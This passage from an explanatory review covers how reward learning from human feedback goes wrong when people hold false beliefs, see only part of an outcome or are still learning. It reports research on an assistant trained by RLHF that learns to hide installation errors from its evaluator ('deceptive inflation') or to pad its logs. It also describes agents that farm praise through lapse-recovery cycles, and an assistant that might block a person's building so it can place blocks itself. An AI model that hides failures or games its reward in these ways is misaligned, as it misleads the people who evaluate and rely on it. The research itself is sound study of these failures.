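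The error in the learned reward also persists after the teammate's mistaken belief is corrected. Suppose the teammate learns after five corrections that the floor is dry and starts pushing the robot back to the short route. Each push divides the odds that w = 6 by only about 8, because a teammate with w = 6 would lose only 2 in reward by choosing the short route and would do so by mistake 12% of the time. The teammate has to push nine times before the robot takes the short route again.

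*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated people who underestimated how often a move would go astray. The learner assumed that their choices were noisily optimal given the true odds. The error in the learned reward grew with the error in the people's belief.

### Changing what people believe while the goal stays fixed

Simulated people hold whatever beliefs a programmer gives them. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 211 people that tested whether real feedback depends on beliefs in this way. All participants had the same goal, which was to help a cartoon elf plan a route across a grid to a cookie without falling into holes. Half saw a grassy landscape and half an icy one, and all rated how likely the elf was to slip on a path beside the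 holes.

Participants then read, at random, either that the ground was stable and the edges completely safe or that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. They again rated the risk of slipping, then gave three types of feedback in random order. In one game they chose between two routes, in another they dragged points on a planned route to correct it, and in the third they placed obstacles that forced the elf to stop and replan. For each game, the researchers measured whether the participant's routes were closer to the best routes for slippery ground or to the best routes for stable ground.

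Shaheen and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the instructions' effect on feedback passed through the rated risk. They estimated how much the instructions changed the rated risk and how strongly the rated risk predicted feedback among people given the same instructions, then multiplied the two estimates.

| | Grassy landscape | Icy landscape |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the instructions on rated risk | −1.326 | −0.918 |
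| Effect of rated risk on feedback | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect of the instructions, through rated risk | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Remaining direct effect of the instructions | −0.475 | −0.662 |

On grass, reading that the ground was stable moved people's feedback 0.593 standard deviations towards the direct routes by changing what they believed about the risk. Both intervals exclude zero. The effects did not differ significantly between the three types of feedback, so a designer can't expect to avoid the problem by replacing comparisons with corrections.

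The experiment firmly establishes that the instructions changed the feedback, because they were randomly assigned. It is less certain how much of this change came through beliefs, because the ratings were not randomised, and a cautious person might both rate the ground as slippery and prefer careful routes. The researchers reduced this problem by controlling for ratings and routes recorded before the manipulation. The instructions also had a direct effect that the ratings did not explain, and on ice it was twice as large as the indirect effect through the ratings. Some of the direct effect may come from beliefs that a single rating failed to capture, and some from simple compliance. The researchers tried to avoid giving orders by wording the instructions as descriptions of the ground, but the danger version began with "BE CAREFUL!"

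The setting was also unlike a real kitchen. It was a small grid, most participants were undergraduates, and the two descriptions of the ground were as different as possible, whereas everyday misconceptions are often subtle. The researchers measured feedback but did not train a robot on it. Participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, which kept their beliefs from changing during the study. A real teammate can learn by watching the robot, but Shaheen and colleagues doubt that this is enough to correct mistaken beliefs. A cautious person may stop the robot before it can show that the action they fear is safe. For example, the teammate who always pushes the robot away from the edge never sees it carry a full cup there without spilling.

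### Beliefs about what the agent can do

A teammate who knows that the floor is dry may still push the robot away from the edge because they think it has an unsteady grip. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) study such beliefs in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that never makes a mistake and much worse for one that does. A person comparing two short clips of driving therefore has to imagine how well the car would repeat what it did and how it would continue after the clip ends.

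Dandekar and colleagues' preference model replaces the return of each clip with a sum of advantages. The advantage of an action is how much better it is to take that action now and then follow some policy than to follow that policy from the start. Earlier work used the optimal policy, but their model uses the policy that the person believes the agent will have after training.

They tested this with a simulated car. Some participants first watched it drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some saw no video. All then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more careful. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash favoured the careful clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen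 no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. This evidence is therefore weaker than the elf experiment's, though the effect is in the same direction.

Unlike a false belief about the floor, a belief about the agent's ability ought to affect the feedback. Dandekar and colleagues showed this with simulated raters in a grid with cliffs, where the agent made some of its moves at random and the raters assumed a rate of random moves. When the agent never moved at random, training on the preferences of raters who assumed no random moves gave an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for raters who expected half the moves to be random. When half the moves were random, the returns were −8.45 and −7.36 respectively, so the raters who expected random moves produced the better result. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best return, but when one move in ten was random,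 raters who assumed none did better than those who knew the true rate.

A learner can still draw the wrong conclusion from sensible feedback. If the robot's grip really is unsteady, the teammate is right to keep it away from the edge. But if the robot records the correction as a dislike of the edge, it will keep avoiding the edge after an engineer repairs its gripper. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters recordings of the agent's current behavior before asking for their preferences. They add that the recordings must be representative, because a developer could steer the ratings by hiding failures.

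### Feedback from a partial view

A person whose general beliefs about the world are accurate can still misjudge a case when part of it is hidden from them. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse RLHF with evaluators who see only some of what happens. Their evaluator receives a series of observations, forms a belief about what actually happened, and chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, using the expected return under that belief instead of the actual return. Standard RLHF doesn't account for this belief. With unlimited comparisons, and if a given state always produces the same observation, it learns how good each course of action looks to the evaluator and trains the agent to maximise that.

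The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software on a user's computer. It can run the installation normally, which records any errors in a log, or add an instruction that discards error messages. The evaluator reads only the log, so an empty log could mean that the assistant skipped the installation, or that it tried, failed and discarded the errors.

In an invented example of how this goes wrong, the installation succeeds half the time, for a return of 6. A failure with a visible error returns −5, and a hidden failure returns −8 because the user discovers it later. Skipping the installation returns 0. An evaluator who sees an empty log and considers a skipped installation and a hidden failure equally likely values that log at 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 8 = −4.

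| | Errors shown | Errors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Return after success | 6 | 6 |
| Return after failure | −5 | −8 |
| Evaluator's estimate after failure | −5 | −4 |
| True average | 0.5 | −1 |
| Average as the evaluator sees it | 0.5 | 1 |

Hiding errors is worse for the user but looks better to the evaluator, so the trained assistant hides them. With these numbers, it stops only if the evaluator believes there is more than a 62.5% chance that an empty log means a failure was hidden. Lang and colleagues trained agents on choices from simulated evaluators and found that the agents stopped hiding errors exactly at the point they had calculated for the example.

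They call this behaviour *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the evaluator overestimates the agent's results by more than under the best policy, and that the agent scores higher for it. The definition does not require intent to deceive. Training reinforces whatever makes the logs look better, including discarding errors.

Too much suspicion also distorts what the assistant learns. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which the user would rather not have to read. If the log shows nothing, an evaluator who doubts that the installation succeeded will give it a low rating, so the assistant learns to produce long logs. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, in which the agent gets the evaluator to underestimate its work less but lowers the true return. They prove that when each state always produces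 the same observation, a policy that is optimal for standard RLHF but not for the true reward must show at least one of these two faults, compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not have chosen.

A learner that knew exactly what the evaluator believes could sometimes avoid both faults. In the logging example, the feedback would then determine the return of every course of action, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. It would not do so in the hidden-error example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant would have discarded errors. From the evaluator's choices, the learner can infer only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. A return function that gives a very high reward to success with error messages switched off, and a correspondingly low one to success with them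 on, fits the feedback perfectly, but an agent that optimised it would still hide errors.

This ambiguity is more serious than potential shaping, because it can change which policy is best even if the world stays the same. Lang and colleagues tested both examples at two levels of suspicion. A learner that ignored the evaluator's partial view failed in all four cases, and one that knew the evaluator's beliefs found the optimal policy in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case did not fully determine the return.

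These tests gave the learner the evaluator's exact beliefs, which nobody would have in practice. But Lang and colleagues prove that if the feedback would determine the return under the correct beliefs, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. They also doubt that people form beliefs about the complete state of a complex system, and suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them. Another option is to pay for some evaluations in which the person sees everything.

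### Options the person never considered

Even a robot that sees the whole outcome may be mistaken about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shopper doesn't notice that the shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts in a dull wrapper. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

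The robot can also make the opposite mistake and miss an option that the person had. It did this with the middle route in the kitchen, which made it overconfident. If it wrongly assumed that the teammate knew about the middle route, it would be too unsure, giving w = 6 a probability of 78% instead of 98%.

Freedman and colleagues compared different errors a robot can make about which options a person had, using grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from one set of options, and the robot interpreted the demonstration as a choice from a different set. They measured regret relative to a robot that knew the real options, so regret could be negative if the mistake happened to help.

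| Did the person have the best option? | Options the robot assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real ones and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the real ones and others | −0.001 |
| No | All the real ones and others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the real ones and others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every type of error because the robot's belief usually didn't change enough to alter its behaviour. The average regrets for the first two types cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues give a proof that explains this. If the person would choose the same option from either of two sets, any harm from interpreting the choice with the wrong set is matched by an equal benefit from swapping the actual and assumed sets. The expected regret is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

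In the last row, the robot can learn the opposite of the truth. In one case, the person had two paths available, both long and both through lava, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained that path and shorter ones through less lava, but not the worse path the person had rejected. Because the demonstration was the worst option in its set, the robot concluded that the person wanted to walk as far as possible through as much lava as possible.

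Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options when in doubt, so that the set is likely to include whatever the person rejected. But this did badly in one of their own tests. The sets in the table were random, while this test used a realistic bias: the person considered only paths that end at the goal, as people tend to do when they hear the word "goal". The robot assumed a larger set, including a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and learned a badly wrong reward, with a regret of 0.666. A larger set protects against a complete reversal, but it also leads the robot to treat options the person never considered as rejected, as with the peanuts.

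A robot can notice some of these errors. If the person does something the robot thought impossible, its set of the person's options must be wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then return to a safe default policy.

### Means rewarded as ends

People also give feedback on progress. A teammate who wants clean dishes may approve when the robot fills the sink, even though they don't value a full sink in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how a learner can come to reward the full sink. It distinguishes a state's reward, which is immediate, from its *value*, which also includes the rewards it is likely to lead to. Many reward learners assume that people compare two fragments of behaviour by the rewards inside them. If people also consider the value of the state in which each fragment ends, some of that value gets into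 the learned reward.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. This happens with unlimited data if the person compares single steps from a shared starting state and such comparisons link all the states. The finding that comparisons of fragments leave little ambiguity about the reward depends on people judging only the rewards inside each fragment, so it does not apply to people who look ahead.

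Rewarding an agent for reaching states that people consider promising can be harmful, as Marklund and colleagues show with a three-state example. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches the instrumental goal. There it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, from which it returns to the common state. The rewards are 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal and M at the terminal goal.

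With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 17 steps, or 1.12 per step, the best possible result.

| | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value, relative to the common state | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 |

The instrumental goal has a high value because the reward of 20 is only one step away. If the learner mistakes value for reward, an agent that stays there gets 16.8 per step under the learned reward, while one that goes round the whole cycle gets only (16.8 + 18.9)/17 = 2.1 per step. The agent therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average of any policy.

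The agent can also get stuck when the learned reward is a weighted average of the true reward and the value, even if the value has only a small weight. With the numbers above, a weight of about 13% is enough. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, 0.2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed weight, however small, the agent gets stuck if M is large enough and ε small enough.

When a learned reward contains value, the agent gets a bonus for being in a promising state. This bonus is never subtracted later, as it would be in potential shaping, so the agent can collect it again at every step.

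An environment is vulnerable when its high-reward states are hard to revisit and it also has a state with high value but low reward where the agent can stay or to which it can easily return. Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. The learned reward was high on the ladder, and completing the level would have ended the game and all further reward.

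They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the system learns from comparisons of transcripts, it may learn to reward each short success. A cured patient provides no more of these successes, so the system would earn the most reward by asking for one minute again and again. A developer could notice and correct this fault, but the system might then reward another intermediate step instead.

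The theorem about small weights applies only to the three-state example, and real learned rewards probably won't be an exact weighted average of reward and value. The outcome also depends on which forward-looking quantity the feedback reflects. Marklund and colleagues cite work showing that if people judge each action by its advantage over the best available action, a learner that mistakes the exact advantage for the reward still finds an optimal policy. With the advantage as its reward, an agent that stands still when it could make progress loses reward instead of collecting it. But agents performed poorly in experiments where the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

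### Inferring beliefs and reward together

One way to handle false beliefs is to infer them along with the reward. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) does this for ratings. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner designed to avoid hardwood floors because it gets stuck on them. An owner who doesn't know this sees it skip the living room and gives it a low rating, although it did the best it could. A learner that infers only the reward would conclude that the owner doesn't care much about clean floors, or prefers a different route.

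Their method searches for the pairs of reward and belief about the robot's dynamics that best explain the person's ratings. For each pair, it computes the policy the person would expect the robot to follow, which is noisily optimal for that reward under that belief. The predicted rating is the highest possible rating multiplied by the geometric mean of the probabilities that this policy gives to the robot's actual actions, so a robot that does what the person expected gets a high rating. The method starts with a prior over rewards and beliefs, then adjusts an approximate posterior over both until it fits the ratings.

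Gong and Zhang tested the method on simulated people, some of whom believed, for example, that the "up" command moved the robot down. They also ran a study in which a coffee-carrying robot's appearance gave users false beliefs about it. They report that the method recovered true preferences better than the alternatives, and that methods that assumed users' beliefs were correct could infer the opposite of what users wanted.

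These results depend on assumptions that the method doesn't test. The reward must be a weighted sum of features chosen in advance, the robot must know its own true dynamics, and people must rate according to this formula, with a known amount of noise. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a belief is part of the planner, and Gong and Zhang can learn it because they fix the rest of the planner. If users were just generous with high ratings, the method would have to attribute this to a preference or a belief.

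In the kitchen, even a robot that considers false beliefs can't always tell them from preferences. Suppose it starts with a 45% probability that the teammate dislikes the edge, 45% that the teammate doesn't mind it and knows the floor is dry, and 10% that the teammate doesn't mind it but expects a spill on one trip in three. The first and third hypotheses predict every push equally well, so the odds between them stay at 4.5 to 1 however many pushes follow. The robot is no longer almost certain of the wrong reward, but it still gives that reward a probability of about 82% and takes the long route.

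To tell the two explanations apart, the robot needs a situation in which they predict different feedback. Empty cups can't spill, so a teammate who only fears a spill has no reason to push the robot away from the edge when the cups are empty, while one who dislikes the edge will probably push as before. If the teammate doesn't push during one trip near the edge with empty cups, the probability of the false belief rises from 18% to 65%, and after a second such trip it rises to 94%. This conclusion also assumes that a teammate who dislikes the edge does so whether the cups are full or empty, but a teammate might dislike seeing only full cups there.

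The robot could also learn about the beliefs first, in tasks where it already knows the goal. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) does this by estimating how users think the world responds to their actions, then using the estimate to interpret their demonstrations of tasks whose goal is unknown. In its simulations, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed on demonstrations from users with mistaken beliefs, and the corrected version recovered accurate rewards. A suitable first task for the kitchen teammate would be to carry a full jug to the table as quickly as possible without spilling. If they take the long way round, they probably think the floor is wet. The robot can then use this belief to interpret their pushes, as long as they still hold it when they push.

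## What changes when the person giving feedback is also doing the work?

A teammate who shares the work gives a robot more evidence than an outside rater does. Their actions show what they want, they may go out of their way to teach, and the robot can ask them questions. But this evidence is harder to interpret, because the teammate is still learning the job and their behavior depends partly on the robot. They praise it for doing better than last time, and they work around it when correcting it would take too long. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) points out that most earlier research on aligning robots with people's values had the person supervise the robot or demonstrate the task.

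### What a working teammate reveals

*Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) gives the example of a person and a robot unloading a dishwasher. The person takes the glasses and china, which they don't trust the robot to handle, and leaves the cutlery to the robot. The robot can learn from this division of labour without any ratings.

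The person's choice also depends on what they expect the robot to do. Suppose a heavy pot can only be moved if the person and the robot lift it together, while the person can carry a jug alone. A person who doubts that the robot will help with the pot takes the jug, even if the pot matters more to them, and a robot that ignores this doubt will conclude that they care more about the jug. Zhao and colleagues' robot models its partner as optimistic, choosing each action as if the robot will respond with the best complementary one.

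People who know the robot is learning may also act to teach it. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) model a person who considers what the robot will learn from each action, and a robot that takes this into account when interpreting the actions. For example, a teammate might carry a cup in an exaggerated curve around the counter to show that the edge is off limits. A robot that mistakes this for an ordinary demonstration may conclude that the teammate prefers wide curves.

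The same problem arises with words. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), a speaker helps a listener pick mushrooms and can either name one to take or describe what a feature, such as a colour, is worth. The speaker values an utterance at

(1/H) × (reward from the present choice) + (1 − 1/H) × (average reward from future choices),

where H is the number of choices the listener will make before receiving more help. If H is 1, naming the best mushroom works best. As H grows, describing a feature becomes better, because the listener can apply the description to mushrooms the speaker has never seen.

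A listener that overestimates H may mistake a remark about the mushrooms at hand for a statement about what matters most in general. Sumers and colleagues reduce this risk by inferring H together with the reward. In an online experiment, their listener recovered people's reward functions.

A robot that assumes its teammate is teaching can perform worse if the teammate isn't. Zhao and colleagues compared robots that modeled their partner as a teacher with robots that modeled their partner as optimistic. When the simulated partners made no mistakes, each kind of robot did best with the kind of partner it modeled. In a pilot study, five people cleared away objects with four robots. In the last round, teams with the two robots that modeled an optimistic partner earned 86% and 72% of the best possible reward, while teams with the robot that modeled a teacher earned 48%. Teams with a robot that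 learned a single combined reward for the whole team earned 62%. The researchers did not test these differences statistically because the sample was small, but the results suggest that people who are busy with a task may teach less than the theory assumes.

Asking the teammate avoids some of this guesswork. In the kitchen, the robot initially considers w = 6 and w = 0 equally likely, so the short route has an expected return of −7. If it asked and got a truthful answer, it would take the long route for −8 when w = 6 and the short route for −4 when w = 0, an average of −6. The answer is worth 1 on the first trip and up to 10 over ten trips, minus any penalty for interrupting the teammate. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages such questions because it trains an assistant to produce single replies that people rate highly, whereas an assistance game rewards a question if the answer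 improves later help enough.

A robot can also seek information without speaking. The robot that reached 86% in the pilot favoured situations in which the person's next action would reveal most about their preferences. In simulation, it did not do significantly better than the robot that reached 72% in the pilot, and it received less reward in the first round, when it sometimes did nothing.

### Praise for improvement

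People judge behaviour against what they expect, and a robot's earlier behaviour shapes that expectation. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green cells. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds, a "bad" dog walked through the green cells, an "alright" dog avoided them by a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted path. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50, with scolding and a mild electric shock at the negative end and praise and treats at the positive end.

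The first step of the third round was identical for all three dogs, but its mean rating was 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. A fixed reward for that step can't explain why the rating changed sign.

TAMER, an earlier method, treats each rating as an example of a fixed reward for the action just taken, regardless of the agent's current policy. It fits a function to the ratings and chooses the action with the highest predicted rating. COACH, proposed by MacGlashan and colleagues, treats the rating as the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the agent's current policy would do on average. An action's advantage therefore changes as the agent learns.

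The two methods can diverge even when the teammate's ratings are perfectly consistent. For a teammate with w = 6, three routes through the kitchen have these returns: −10 for the short one along the edge, −8 for the long one, and −5 for the middle one, which avoids the edge in 5 steps. If the teammate rates each trip by its advantage over the robot's current habit, the ratings are as follows.

| Robot's current habit | Rating for the short route | Rating for the long route | Rating for the middle route |
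|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0 | +2 | +5 |
| Long route | −2 | 0 | +3 |
| Middle route | −5 | −3 | 0 |

A simple TAMER-style learner averages each route's ratings and takes the route with the highest average. Suppose a robot using this method starts with the short route, tries the long one, receives +2 and adopts it. The next trip along the long route gets 0 because it is no longer an improvement, so the average falls to 1. The robot then tries the middle route, receives +3 and adopts that. Three more trips there get 0 each, which lowers the middle route's average to 0.75. Since this is below 1, the robot goes back to the long route, although the middle one is best and the teammate never criticised it. It returns to the middle route only after the long route gets −3.

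COACH avoids this mistake. After each rating, it changes the policy in the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, by an amount proportional to the rating. A rating of 0 changes nothing, so the robot keeps to the middle route. This suits trainers who praise less as the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues also report that, on a physical robot, TAMER unlearned a behaviour when praise tapered off.

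An agent that plans ahead to maximize praise can do worse. If the robot lapses from the middle route to the short one and then recovers, the ratings of −5 and +5 cancel. But if the teammate scolds lapses only half as strongly as they praise recoveries, each cycle of lapse and recovery earns the robot a net 2.5. Earlier research found that agents that treated human feedback as reward often learned to repeat such cycles.

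COACH avoids these errors by learning a policy without a reward function, but this makes it less useful when the world changes. If someone blocks the middle route, a robot that has learned the routes' returns can switch to the long one, while a COACH robot may need new ratings to choose between the remaining routes. MacGlashan and colleagues prove only that COACH reaches a local optimum, and the proof assumes that the ratings match the advantage on average. The dog experiment doesn't fully support this assumption. The alright dog behaved the same way in the third round as it always had, so its advantage was zero, but its mean rating was the lowest of the three. Participants may have been punishing it for failing to improve.

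### A human who is still learning the task

A teammate's actions can mislead the robot while the teammate is still finding out what works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner who acts, receives rewards and improves over time. A predictor sees the learner's situations and actions but not the rewards, and must estimate the reward function after each step. In the paper's example, a service recommends films to someone who tries several genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most.

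They consider two assumptions about the learner. A *no-regret learner* may make any mistakes at first, as long as their average loss per round, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero. A *Boltzmann learner* chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula, using their current estimate of the rewards instead of the true rewards. The estimate must approach the true rewards fast enough that its average error also shrinks to zero.

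| What the predictor tries to recover | From a no-regret learner | From a Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| An action as good as the best one | Possible | Conjectured |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational person would take each action | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The value of every action | Impossible | Possible |

To find a no-regret learner's best action, the predictor can copy the learner's last action. In a task with only one situation, if the learner's total regret after T rounds is at most f(T), the predictor's is at most 1 + f(T). With f(T) = √T, the predictor's bound is about 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds.

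Nothing more is guaranteed, because for any prediction method, there is some no-regret learner for whom the total error in the estimated values grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, a viewer who tries every genre once and then watches only thrillers behaves the same way whether they like comedies almost as much or can't stand them. If the thrillers run out, the service has no basis for choosing what to offer next.

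A Boltzmann learner reveals more because they keep choosing inferior options, and they choose an option less often the worse it is. If a viewer has watched 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries, and β = 1, the service can estimate that a thriller is worth ln(60/30) = 0.69 more than a comedy, and a comedy ln(30/10) = 1.10 more than a documentary. The viewer's early experiments distort these counts, but less so as the record grows. The method requires knowing β and the sum of the rewards for all actions.

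Both assumptions require the learner to succeed eventually. They exclude the person at the slot machines who gives up on the better machine after a few unlucky tries, because that person's loss continues in every round. The predictor also only watches, while a working robot affects what its teammate gets to try. If a robot acted on the copying rule and kept bringing whatever the teammate last chose, the teammate might stop experimenting before finding what they like.

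### When tolerance looks like preference

People also adapt to the robot. *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma et al., 2023) defines a person's flexibility as the number of different policies they are willing to follow for their own part of a shared task. In its experiment, 20 people cooked and delivered soup with a helper agent in a version of the video game Overcooked. In one condition, participants could adapt to the helper by using a bowl it had passed to them, or they could fetch their own. Only 6 adapted, and 2 of those finished the task, while all 10 who fetched their own bowl finished.

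In the other condition, participants followed a fixed plan. Everyone finished, taking 46 seconds on average compared with 93 seconds when they could choose, and they reported less frustration and mental effort. So adapting to the helper took extra time and effort, and many people preferred not to do it.

Bhambri and colleagues also trained agents on comparisons from simulated humans. The agents did worse when the simulated human switched between three policies than when it followed only one, especially in a task that required cooperation. The researchers conclude that human flexibility makes reward learning harder, although some of the decline may come from the difficulty of working with three kinds of partner. They did not test whether an agent would mistake a human's accommodation for a preference.

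That could happen in the kitchen. Suppose the teammate dislikes the robot using the edge, so w = 6, but has to put down their own work to push it away, which lowers their return by 3. Pushing now gives a return of −8 − 3 = −11, compared with −10 for letting the robot pass, so they push only 27% of the time. They have a 21% chance of letting five trips in a row pass.

A robot that ignores the time a push takes expects a teammate who dislikes the edge (w = 6) to push on 88% of trips. After five trips without a push, it puts the odds that the teammate dislikes the edge at about 1 to 38,000. A robot that accounts for that time still gives this a probability of 17% after the same five trips. If the teammate then finds time to push, the second robot switches to the long route after one push, while the first needs three in a row.

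A teammate who thinks ahead might push on the first trip, because doing so leaves them only 1 worse off than letting the robot pass and 2 better off on every later trip. An assistance game creates this incentive to teach, but the teammate has it only if they realise that the robot will learn from the push. If they think it will return to the edge on the next trip anyway, they have no reason to interrupt their work.

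### What experiments with teams can check

Researchers can measure whether a robot has learned the right reward only if they know what that reward is, so they usually assign it. In the experiment in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), the person and the robot each have their own reward function, and there is no common true reward to test either one against. Such an experiment can still show what happens when the robot adopts the person's reward function.

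Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, assigned the reward. Each of 135 participants commanded three simulated robot scouts looking for a safe path across an unknown map. The game told only the participant how much weight to give to saving time, investigating bombs, exploring and collecting resources. In each round, the scouts proposed moves, and the participant accepted or rejected them. The scouts assumed that this feedback was meant to teach them, so they also considered the responses the participant could have given but didn't.

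One group of 45 saw only the proposals, another saw brief explanations of their benefits, and a third saw full explanations that included the costs and the scouts' current estimate of the weights. The rank correlation between the scouts' estimate and the true weights was 0.2 with proposals alone, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. If no goals are tied, a correlation of 0.5 means the scouts ordered about 75% of pairs of goals correctly, compared with 60% at 0.2 and 50% by guessing.

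The scouts learned in the same way in all three groups, so the explanations must have improved the participants' feedback. The scouts' learning did not differ significantly between brief and full explanations, but people who saw full explanations understood the scouts' estimate better. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have been unable to use this extra understanding because they could only accept or reject three proposals. The participants never moved on the map themselves, so the study tests shared goals and communication better than it tests shared work.

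In the Minecraft experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the person and the assistant worked side by side. The researchers assigned each participant a house to build and hid its design from the assistant. Every correct block earned 1 point and every wrong one lost 1, so the researchers could measure exactly how much the assistant helped. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four more times in random order: alone, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, with the new assistant, and with an expert human. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone.

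Training this assistant was difficult because there are about 10^400 possible designs. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, since most blocks placed without knowing the design are wrong. The AssistanceZero method instead uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search algorithm to compare possible actions using those predictions. In tests with a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158.

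The researchers also tried rewarding an assistant only for the blocks it placed, which made the signal less noisy. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

The assistant needed a realistic simulated human to train with. Models that only imitated recorded players predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, completing about 9% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. Adding planning raised completion to 26% with almost the same prediction accuracy, and assistants trained with these combined models generally worked best with the other simulated humans. But every participant had a fixed design to follow, so the experiment could not show how the assistant would help someone who was still deciding what to build.

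*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) studied which AI partners people like. In the study, 241 people played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and can communicate only through limited hints. Each person played four games with one AI player and four with another, rated both as teammates, and earned a dollar for every point of their average score. The researchers had already measured how each AI player behaved with other AI players. The table leaves out one AI player that moved at random.

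| Measure of the AI player | Correlation with its teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Score with the human | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated AI players | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of its actions | 0.30 |
| How often it discarded a card known to be playable | −0.20 |

The score the AI and human earned together explained only about 4% of the variation in ratings, even though participants were paid for that score. Obvious mistakes also seemed to matter. Participants could flag a partner's move as questionable, and 43% of the flags raised after the AI played a card were for cards it had enough information to identify as unplayable.

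Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding playable cards one percentage point more often would lower the teamwork rating by 9 points on a scale of 35. The estimate goes beyond their data, because no AI player except the random one made this mistake more than 0.5% of the time. The AI players also differed in many other ways, so the correlations can't show what caused the ratings.

Hanabi's rules define the score, but no similar standard defines whether a participant was right to like a partner. If a robot learned its reward from ratings like these, it might avoid a move that looks foolish at first but helps later, even if its teammate would have been happy with the result.

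## How much harm can a nearly right reward do?

A nearly right reward can do the teammate no harm, or it can lose them most of what they care about. The harm arises in two steps. First, an error in the robot's model of the human produces an error in the learned reward. Then the robot optimises that reward and incurs *regret*, the true return it loses by not following the best policy. Either step can shrink or magnify an error, so a small error in the human model or in the reward can still lead to large regret.

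### Human models that are wrong but good enough

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in a model of human behaviour are harmless. Their learner has unlimited data and finds a reward that, according to its model, would produce exactly the behaviour it observes. They ask whether this reward has the same best policies as the true reward and, as a stricter test, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

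| What the learner assumes about the person | Condition for learning which policies are best | Condition for learning how all policies rank |
|---|---|---|
| They always act optimally | The assumption is exactly right | None: the data never settle this |
| They are Boltzmann-rational | They choose the best actions most often, and every other action sometimes | Only β is wrong |

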